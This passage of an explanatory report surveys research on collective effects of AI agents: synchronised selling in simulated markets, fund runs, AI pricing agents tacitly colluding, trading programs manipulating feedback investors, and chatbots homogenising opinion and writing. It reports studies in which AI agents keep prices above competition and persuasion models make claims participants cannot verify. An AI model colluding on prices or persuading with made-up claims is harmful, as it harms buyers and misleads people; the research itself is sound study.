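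An agent with a negative view of one company sells its shares and buys another's, so even if all agents agree, they mostly move money between companies. Individual share prices can move a lot while the market as a whole barely changes. The risk rules, by contrast, make agents reduce all of a client's holdings at once. Half of the simulated agents reduce holdings whenever volatility goes above a target, and 30% halve them when the client has lost more than 15% from the peak. All the agents measure volatility in the same way from the same prices, so many reach their limits on the same day.

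Speed adds to the problem. Kohli compared these agents with older automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different dates. The always-on agents caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, although at a 5% market share the uncertainty range extends almost to no difference. Ordinary statistics would not reveal these effects, since the market's volatility over ten simulated years was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of it.

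Most of the damage came from many agents selling together at the start, and the feedback loop in the three-round example added less. Kohli assumes that the price moves with the square root of the unabsorbed orders, so an order four times as large moves it only twice as far, and a chain of sales fades quickly. Even when Kohli switched to proportional price moves and gave every agent a risk rule, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, compared with 0.5 in the example.

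The choice of model did matter when one company's model went wrong. Kohli fed some agents an overly pessimistic view of the news for five days and measured the largest fall that this caused:

| Agents that received the false view | Largest fall in the market |
|---|---|
| 10% (one of ten equal companies) | 0.19% |
| 40% (the largest supplier to businesses) | 0.67% |
| 80% (the largest consumer chatbot) | 1.05% |
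| All | about 1.2% |

When every company's agents received the false view, the fall was nearly the same whether one company dominated or ten shared the market equally. This agrees with the commentary experiment by Ross and colleagues.

Kohli also replayed seven real episodes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents would have deepened the 2020 crash, in which the 20 companies' shares lost 39.7%, by another 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they sold early and bought back before the lowest point, which made the fall 1.5 points smaller. Agents of this kind are therefore most dangerous in fast crashes.

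Kohli's finding that the choice of model hardly affects market-wide selling comes partly from the simulation's design. Every agent gets its risk rules from the same fixed set, whichever company supplies its model, so switching companies cannot change when the rules make agents sell. Real advisers may let a language model decide when to reduce risk. In that case, copies of one model might all sell at the same time, and using different models might help. Kohli also leaves out traders who would buy cheaply from the agents or sell ahead of them, and acknowledges that these traders could soften or worsen price falls.

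An honest agent of this kind could tell its client exactly when it would sell, and each agent's rule is reasonable for its own client. The danger lies largely in the agents' combined rules and holdings. Pooling these would show how much the agents would sell in total on a day with a given level of volatility, but estimating the effect on prices would still require market data.

### A run on a sound fund

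In a third study, *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI systems act as investors in a fund that can fail because its investors expect one another to leave. The European Central Bank (ECB) published the study as a working paper without adopting its views.

The fund has 50 investors with one unit of money each, and 30 of them can act. An investor who withdraws today gets 1. To pay that out, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry. Investors who stay share whatever remains after the fund has earned its return. If $r$ is the return per unit invested and $W$ other investors withdraw, staying pays

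$$\frac{50-1.25\,W}{50-W}\times r$$

Suppose the return is 1.2. Staying pays 1.2 if nobody else withdraws, 1.125 if ten others do, exactly 1 if twenty do, and 0.79 if all 29 do. Withdrawing pays 1, so each investor should stay if fewer than twenty others withdraw and leave if more do. When the return is below 1, everyone should leave, and when it is above about 1.5, everyone should stay whatever the others do. In between, the right choice depends on what the others will do.

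Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor. One kind, *Q-learning* programs, learns by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. These programs keep a running estimate of what each action pays, usually choose the action with the higher estimate, and try the other at random less and less often. In the basic game, they all withdrew when the return was below a certain level and stayed when it was above that level.

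The programs went wrong when the fund could fail outright, paying 2 with some probability and nothing otherwise. Suppose the fund pays out 80% of the time. Staying then earns 1.6 on average if nobody leaves, and slightly more than 1 if everybody else leaves. But after each round, the program moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payment. Starting from a correct estimate of 1.6, five failures in a row bring it down to 0.94. Withdrawing now looks better, so the program almost never stays and gets few chances to correct its estimate. As more investors leave, staying pays less for the rest. In these experiments, the programs withdrew in large numbers until the chance of payment reached about 85%, even though staying was the better choice at probabilities well below that. Slower learning delayed the run on the fund but did not prevent it.

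The other investors were 30 separate instances of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. The researchers gave them identical instructions and set the temperature to zero to keep the answers consistent. The instances all withdrew when the return was very low and all stayed when it was high. The risk of failure hardly affected their decisions, because they calculated the average payment.

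In the middle range the copies disagreed. Their written reasoning shows they worked out the break-even point almost perfectly, including the figure of twenty in the example above, but made different guesses about what the other investors would do. Some stayed because they expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all. Others withdrew, either because they assumed the rest were equally likely to stay or leave, or because they were preparing for the worst. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between separate runs, which were enough to change which of several sensible lines of reasoning the model followed.

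Giving each instance its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength resolved the disagreement in the game. All of the instances then reasoned that the others would withdraw below some cut-off, and the number of withdrawals closely matched the prediction of economic theory. When the fund's strength was in the uncertain range, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed.

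The language model instances caused fewer needless withdrawals than the Q-learning programs, but an overseer would have found it harder to predict how many would withdraw. These results come from one language model, and the wording of its instructions affected them. Fewer instances chose the action equivalent to withdrawing when the researchers removed all mention of funds and money.

An honest instance in this game could report exactly where the trigger lies, which is more than the lorry-booking agents needed to know, but not whether twenty others would leave. The Q-learning programs fail differently, because even if they reported their estimates honestly, they would report that staying pays less than withdrawing. Pooling the estimates of all thirty would only repeat the mistake, but pooling their records of every past payment would show that staying had paid more on average.

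### Why the three studies disagree

Ross and colleagues attribute market instability to similarity between the models, Kohli attributes it to synchronised risk rules, and Anand and colleagues find that copies of one model do not act alike. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the studies allow their agents to do.

The market of Ross and colleagues has a single stock, so an agent that thinks it overpriced can only sell or hold, and agreement between agents moves the whole market. Kohli's agents can sell one company and buy another, which mostly cancels out across the market. The two results would probably have been closer if both studies had used one stock or both had used twenty. Ross and colleagues also found mechanical synchrony in their market. Agents of different families reached their cash and share limits at similar times, and the main thing they shared was an identical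 starting portfolio.

Whether copies act alike seems to depend on whether the information they are given determines the right answer. In the trading experiment, the estimate and the comments pointed to a particular order, and any copy that read them carefully would choose it. In the fund's middle range, the instructions did not determine the right answer, because it depended on the other copies' answers. A real sell-off involves both situations. The news may clearly favour selling, while the decision to hold on depends on guessing whether others will hold.

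Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, argue that trading systems that encode market data in similar ways can make varied forecasts on calm days but converge under stress, when similarity matters most. Their model is theoretical, and they present the effect on market stability as a hypothesis. If they are right, a correlation measured over a quiet year would understate the risk.

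### Evidence from real markets, and what supervisors say

Showing that AI agents caused a market crash would require records of which orders came from agents, and Kohli writes that data on their trading "do not yet exist at scale". Blog posts have blamed agents for a cryptocurrency crash in February 2026, but these accounts are unconfirmed.

The closest attempt to use real data is Meng and Chen (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*. They analysed 99.5 million holdings reported by 10,957 US investment managers between 2013 and 2024, and estimated a loop gain of 0.15 to 0.35. By the formula used in the three-round example, this makes losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger. The estimate depends on their model, and the filings are quarterly, so they cannot show a one-day crash. Meng and Chen also infer how many managers use AI from how similar their holdings became, which could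 have other causes.

As an example of how correlated trading algorithms can magnify a small shock, they cite the 12.4% fall in Japan's Nikkei share index on one day in August 2024, after a modest change in interest rates. Trading algorithms are much older and more common than language-model agents. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary of the fund study by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues puts the share of equity trading by machine-learning algorithms at 60–70% in major markets. Meng and Chen give 60–80% for algorithmic trading in general and cite studies from 2011 and 2014, so much of this volume probably comes from conventional programs.

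Supervisors have treated the risk as serious but not yet urgent. In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), it told the committee that it was running scenarios and simulations that would focus on herding, the tendency of traders to copy one another or happen to trade alike.

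Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed this risk on 30 June at the ECB's forum in Sintra, Portugal, in a speech published as *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). According to the Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, she warned that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", and that the danger would be greater if their objectives drifted from the original ones. She also said that investors currently use AI largely for lower-risk tasks such as research, though the use of autonomous agents could grow quickly.

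Her warning covers only part of what the simulations found. In Kohli's model and in the commentary experiment, the problem arises because agents respond to the same triggers, even if their objectives don't drift. The traders who sold on false comments were still trying to trade at the right price, and the risk rules worked as clients had asked.

The speech also signalled a change in regulation, as the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules could handle AI. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that Breeden said those frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve every action. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, and warned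 of larger price swings and pressure on the supply of ready cash.

In June the Bank was also working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank to find out whether agents can cause herding. The work, which the Business Times describes as still under way, also covers whether authorities should have circuit breakers or kill switches to halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

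## Pricing and trading agents that coordinate without an agreement

A market crash is easy to notice, and an exchange can halt trading during one. When sellers keep a price too high, nothing sudden happens, and buyers may never learn what they would have paid if the sellers had competed.

### Two petrol stations

Two petrol stations face each other across a road. Petrol costs each of them €1.50 a litre. Drivers buy 1,000 litres a day from whichever station is cheaper, and split evenly if the prices match. Nobody pays more than €1.70, because a supermarket nearby sells petrol at that price.

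If both stations charge €1.70, each earns €100 a day. Either could cut its price to €1.69, attract every driver and earn €190. If the owners think only about today, they keep undercutting each other until the price is within a cent or two of cost. At €1.51, the competitive price here, each earns €5 a day. A single owner of both stations would charge €1.70, the monopoly price.

Now suppose each owner would respond to the other's price cut by charging €1.51 for five days before returning to €1.70. An owner who cut the price would earn €190 on the first day and €5 on each of the next five, a total of €215, compared with €600 for leaving the price alone. So neither owner cuts, and drivers pay the monopoly price even though the owners have never spoken. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. It depends on rivals responding quickly. If the rival took ten days to notice the cut, the undercutter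 would earn €1,900 in that time instead of €1,000, and five days at €5 afterwards would not cancel the gain. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes removes the delay.

The *profit gain* measures how far sellers have moved from competition towards monopoly. If $\bar\pi$ is a seller's actual profit, $\pi^N$ its profit under competition and $\pi^M$ its profit under monopoly prices, then

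$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

The gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. If both stations charge €1.60, each earns €50, and the gain is 45/95, or 47%.

### Programs that learned to answer a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software can learn this behaviour without being asked to. They used two Q-learning programs, the same trial-and-error type that ran on the simulated fund. The programs sold slightly different products, so the one charging more still kept some customers. Each unit cost 1, and at that cost the competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

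Each program chose among 15 prices and could see only the two prices from the previous period. For each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, it kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge next. It had no information about demand and no instruction to collude, and it could not communicate with the other program.

The profit gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings for how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Early laboratory studies with people almost never found tacit collusion among four sellers.

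High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Waltman and Kaymak had earlier found that programs without memory, which could not have been responding to one another, still held back output. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the conditions that collusion needs. Programs without memory made only modest gains. When the programs gave little weight to future profit, the gain dropped from over 80% to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could by itself account for about 12%.

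The researchers also forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both had settled at 1.78, the other program then cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further, which is hard to explain if prices were merely drifting back to their old level.

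Sceptics have focused on how long this takes. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would mean eight years of experimenting with real customers if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues answer that prices start to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But such training transfers poorly. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to the same level. Collusion also weakened when a competitor entered and left the market at random, and cutting prices was then often profitable.

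### Language models and the fear of a price war

Language models come already trained, so the objection about training time does not apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the experiment with two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4, for 300 periods per run. In every period, each agent received its cost, its own sales and profits, and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods. It also received the plans it had written for itself in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of whether the rival was a person or a program.

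Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the agents' instructions, differing only in the last lines of the opening paragraph. The first repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profitability. The second encouraged the agent to try risky or aggressive prices, and reminded it that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Each version had 21 runs. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both versions, but much higher under the first, where total profits came close to the monopoly level. Even without the reminder, agents given the first version consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting sells more.

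Under the first version of the prompt, prices sometimes went above the monopoly level. Both sellers would have earned more at lower prices, so part of the excess was probably poor pricing rather than successful coordination. Both prompts named a price ceiling of more than twice the monopoly price, which may have pulled prices up but cannot explain the difference between the two versions.

The agents' written plans suggest that prices were high partly because the agents were trying to avoid a price war. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because so few sentences mentioned a price war, and a plan might not affect the next price, the researchers ran a further test. They reset the runs to early periods, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set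 its price again. Prices were substantially higher than without the replacement. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with lower prices for several periods, and this pattern was stronger under the first version of the instructions.

Fish and colleagues report in an August 2026 revision that the results hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and with random noise, unequal demand and pairs of different pricing agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two related findings. In one, language-model firms choosing how much of several goods to produce came to specialise in different goods without communicating directly, so they competed less. In the other, from Affonso (2026), online platforms and their sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents.

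The main experiment is still artificial, with two sellers, constant demand and no way for a newcomer to enter and undercut them. The lack of newcomers is a serious omission, because Calvano and colleagues found that they hindered their programs most. But some firms already use comparable tools. Fish and colleagues mention airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than others. The software may have caused this, or firms with growing market power may be more likely to buy it.

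### Petrol prices in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024). Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred the dates from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. Since stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, the researchers also used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters to separate the software's effect from other causes.

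Margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only where all of the stations had adopted it. If the software had merely predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors and at stations whose competitors had not adopted it. The pattern fits tacit collusion much better. But the study does not show what the programs had learned, because the researchers could see only prices. The software also predates language-model agents, which may behave differently.

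### Speculators that hold back

Traders with private information have a similar reason to hold back. Suppose several speculators know that a share is worth more than its price. If each buys the amount that maximizes its own profit, the price rises to the true value almost immediately, leaving little profit. If they all buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and they earn more in total.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) simulates a market in which Q-learning programs take the place of these speculators. According to *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, the programs earned more than competing traders would when there was little random trading or a lot of it, but not in between.

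When there was little random trading, the programs learned to respond to the price. If one of them bought too heavily, the price passed a threshold and the others traded aggressively for a time, which reduced the first program's profits. When there was a lot of random trading, a program that traded aggressively sometimes lost money through bad luck and then stopped trading aggressively. Goldstein calls the first behaviour "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less informative and reduce liquidity, so other people find it harder to trade without moving the price.

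In the Bloomberg Law column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements. In the quiet markets, each program holds back because the others would respond, so the dispute is mostly about the word "collusion". Brown's objection is stronger for the noisy markets, where no pattern of reward and punishment holds the programs back. Calvano and colleagues require such a pattern before they call high prices collusion.

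In a later paper, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (13 October 2026), the same three researchers gave the programs a planning module, which lets them anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. The simulated market includes *positive-feedback investors*, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Suppose good news raises the true value of a share from 100 to 110 dollars. Several speculators, each of whom might be too small to start a rise alone, buy together until the price reaches 114. The feedback investors then push it to 118, and the speculators sell to them before it drops back to 110. According to the paper's abstract, in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the programs discovered such strategies without communicating, and converged on them when feedback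 trading was strong.

Herding agents cause price swings as a side effect and may lose money in the process. These programs profit from the swings, so their owners have a reason to keep using them.

Goldstein argues that results from programs carry over to real markets more easily than results from people, because a program behaves the same in the laboratory and outside it. Even if this is true of the trading programs, the simulated market may still be unrealistic. Real markets contain other professionals who might spot a repeated pattern and trade against it, and the model limits how much they can do.

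### What an honest seller could report

The pricing agents have far more information about the harm than the instances that booked lorries or recommended a beach. If an overseer asks one of the agents in the Fish experiment why its price is so high, it can truthfully answer that it is trying to avoid a price war, and its written plan would confirm this. It also has its own cost and a long record of prices and sales, from which it could estimate how buyers respond to prices and infer that both sellers may be charging more than they would under competition.

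A pricing agent does not know why a rival's price is high. The rival might have higher costs, follow a simple rule or be another copy of the same model. Firms also have a legal reason to keep their pricing algorithms secret. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients to disclose nothing publicly about these algorithms, since a regulator could treat such information as a signal to competitors.

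An overseer who obtained both agents' plans would see that each was keeping its price high because of how the other might respond. The overseer could also use the two agents' costs and sales records to make a good estimate of the competitive price. Each instance holds only its own seller's motive, so establishing that the sellers are colluding takes information from both, though either instance could suspect it.

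An honest agent may still be wrong about its own strategy. Fish and colleagues considered asking the agents how they would react to various moves by a rival. But Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) had found that current models answer such questions unreliably, so Fish and colleagues reset the simulation and tested the agents' behaviour directly.

Complete knowledge of one pricing agent is not enough to predict its profits. Calvano and colleagues could read everything their programs had learned, including the price each would charge in all 225 situations. The same trained programs had a profit gain of 85% with their original partners and about 20% at first with new ones, and inspecting a single program could not have shown which to expect. Goldstein makes the same point about trading, arguing that it is not sufficient to analyse each algorithm in isolation because the other algorithms form a large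 part of its environment.

### Agreements, RealPage and the state laws

Competition law has traditionally required an agreement, such as two owners meeting to fix a price, so owners who keep their prices high just by watching each other usually do not break it. Goldstein explains that regulators believed people could hardly sustain collusion without communicating, so they looked for evidence of communication or intent. The experiments with programs undermine that belief. Calvano and colleagues warn that a lenient policy may now miss more collusion, but they also see an advantage for the authorities, who can demand a firm's program and test it in ways they could never test a manager.

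The largest American case so far concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024. According to Common Dreams, the department alleged that the software based its recommendations on competitively sensitive information from landlords and their rivals. Common Dreams also cites a White House estimate that algorithmic pricing of this kind cost American renters nearly $4 billion in 2023.

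RealPage settled the case before trial, consenting to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) without admitting anything. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation had described how the software worked, reports that the company must stop surveying landlords for nonpublic information and must remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases or align competitors' prices. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the settlement lasts seven years, or four if the Justice Department considers further oversight unnecessary.

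The settlement carried no fine, and according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*, it did not end the lawsuits by state attorneys general or a class action in Tennessee. The Justice Department also sued six large landlords, some of which have settled. How much will change is disputed. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on mostly as usual.

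RealPage was an easier target than a pair of independent pricing agents would be, because the Justice Department could point to one company that collected rivals' data and used them to recommend rents. The agents in the experiments used only their own records and public prices. The main terms of the settlement would not stop such agents from coordinating.

Two states have since passed their own laws. New York has barred landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software that performs a coordinating function between owners, a rule aimed at services like RealPage's. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to influence a price, which might include a language model that two shops use to watch each other's prices. The law forbids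 using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing others into adopting its recommendations. It also makes cases easier to bring, because the initial complaint need not rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. But the plaintiff must eventually show an agreement or coercion, and neither exists if two shops' agents keep prices up merely to avoid a price war.

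## Small influences on opinion, ideas and well-being added over many users

Chatbots' small influences on what people believe, write and feel can add up over many users, just as a million customers together lose €20,000 when two shops' pricing agents keep a price two cents too high. These influences are harder to measure than a price, because nobody knows what a person would have thought without the conversation.

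Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot seriously harms one in 10,000 of its users each week, perhaps by encouraging someone to stop taking a medicine they need. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is 120,000 people a week, yet nearly every instance could accurately report that its conversation did no harm. A tester who read a week's conversations from 1,000 randomly chosen users would have a 90% chance of finding no harm. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the tester would need about 30,000 users.

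In that example, somebody who read the right conversation could recognise the harm, but many harms cannot be found this way. Suppose that 1% of users would rashly resign from a job this year without a chatbot, and that using one raises the figure to 1.01%. That is again one extra person in 10,000, but nobody could tell from the transcripts which of the 101 resignations was the extra one. Researchers would have to compare people who used the chatbot with people who did not, and they would need more than 15 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pooling the transcripts from every instance would not help, because they do not record what people would have done otherwise.

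### Why a lean adds up and random errors cancel

The effective number of decision-makers leaves out constant mistakes. When instances influence people, this constant part, or *lean*, often matters most.

Suppose ten million voters discuss an election between two candidates with copies of one chatbot, and these conversations change 100,000 votes. If each changed vote is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the changes nearly cancel, and one candidate typically ends up with a net gain of about 316 votes. If 55% of the changed votes go to one candidate, her net gain is about 10,000. In general, if each of $N$ conversations shifts something by a shared amount $b$ plus an independent error of typical size $\sigma$, the total is roughly

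$$Nb \;\pm\; \sigma\sqrt{N}$$

If the number of conversations grows a hundredfold, the total effect of a lean shared by all copies also grows a hundredfold, but the typical total of their independent errors grows only tenfold because those errors partly cancel. While copies share an error, for example because they all read the same false news story, it adds up like a lean.

A lean of this size is hard to detect in a small sample. Someone who read 100 of the conversations that changed a vote would find about 55 changes in the candidate's favour, but chance alone would produce at least 55 nearly one time in five. Like Parfit's harmless torturers, each instance makes a difference that nobody can perceive.

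### How far one conversation moves an opinion

The shift in opinion from a single conversation is easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured it in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

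Compared with the control group, ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research. AI models instructed to persuade by providing information moved them by about 13 points. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers from a firm that had run fundraising for the charity.

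The models' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

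Most of the effect later disappeared. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. They found no detectable effect on new donations.

A lasting shift of 1.9 points is too small for most people to notice in themselves, though it could matter in a close contest if it reached a whole electorate. That reach is doubtful, because the researchers paid people to take part, and few voters will spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of people reached may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. They don't know whether repeated conversations would renew the effect or compound it.

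An honest instance in these experiments could have reported that it was trying to change someone's mind, since its instructions told it to, but it would not have had information on how many other copies were arguing the same side. If rival campaigns use the same model, their efforts may largely cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign has equal access, the company that supplies the model can still influence the outcome by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

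### The same direction in essays and reviews

Most people use chatbots for help with a task rather than to have their minds changed. To test whether such help also pushes their writing toward a particular view, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among those who let the chatbot write much of the text. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and only about half of the 55 used it heavily. People without a strong view may be more willing to let a chatbot write for them, so it is unclear how much of the neutrality came from the chatbot.

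Their second test avoids this problem by using 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students revised their drafts after expert feedback, and the researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students made small changes in many directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons. After a grammar edit by Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the sentence read that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

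Other evidence suggests that models mostly change style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, describes an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, which found that language models made writing more alike but preserved its core content. Both findings may be true, since an essay can keep its subject and most of its arguments while its stance shifts a little.

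Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at peer reviews for a leading AI conference in 2026, where an earlier analysis had found that models wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews. Scores in these reviews were a full point higher on average than in the others. If the models caused the whole difference, they raised the conference's average score by only about 0.2 points, which could be mistaken for a slight improvement in that year's papers. The models' effect may be smaller still, because reviewers who rely on them may be more lenient to begin with.

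An instance that has edited one essay could list the changes it made, and a careful one might notice that it had reversed the meaning of a sentence. It could not report that all the essays had moved in the same direction, because it has no access to the others. Switching to another company's model would not help much either, at least among the three that the researchers tested.

### Better stories that resemble one another

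Chatbots can also narrow the range of people's ideas. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories, and some could request opening ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could request up to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were), and the least creative writers gained most.

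To compare the stories, Doshi and Hauser used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. On a scale of 0 to 100, access to one AI idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the average of the others in its group. The scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about 11% of their range. Every writer had a reason to accept the help, but the collection became less varied. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off.

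*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of the tabulated combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the model's own answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave exactly the same one. In the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers from 25 models seemed to form just two clusters, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver.

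In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found weaknesses. They point out that a similarity of 0.8 means little without something to compare it with. Jiang and colleagues compared it with answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, score about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The original study's answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

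They also rejected the claim of two clusters. Of the responses that the original researchers shared with them, 90% used the river metaphor and only 3% used anything to do with weaving. The river also appeared in 80.5% of new responses from 15 recent models. This correction is hardly reassuring about what happens when millions of people ask, because a single metaphor in 80% or 90% of answers is more concentrated than two clusters of similar size.

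People might be just as repetitive, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by collecting answers from people online, but dropped the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), a separate analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

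A July 2026 preprint, Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, goes further, because it also varies the point at which people use AI. Native and non-native speakers of English wrote creative metaphors without AI, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that only helped to explain a metaphor they had thought of themselves. The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the rest of its group, so a higher number means less variety:

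| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI refined the writer's own idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers were more varied than the native speakers, presumably because they drew on other languages. AI ideas reduced variety in both groups and left no detectable difference between them. When people supplied the metaphors, most of the variety survived, although the AI-polished explanations still became more alike. Dong and Yakura then had three models play the participants, using details such as each person's age, education and first language. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, and the most varied simulated group reached about 75% of the diversity of the people who had no AI. If some of those people secretly used AI, the true gap is larger.

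People's ideas may stay more alike after they stop using an AI tool. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students and found that their creative gains vanished when they lost access to ChatGPT, but their ideas were still more alike 30 days later. The sample was small, and the result needs repeating with newer models.

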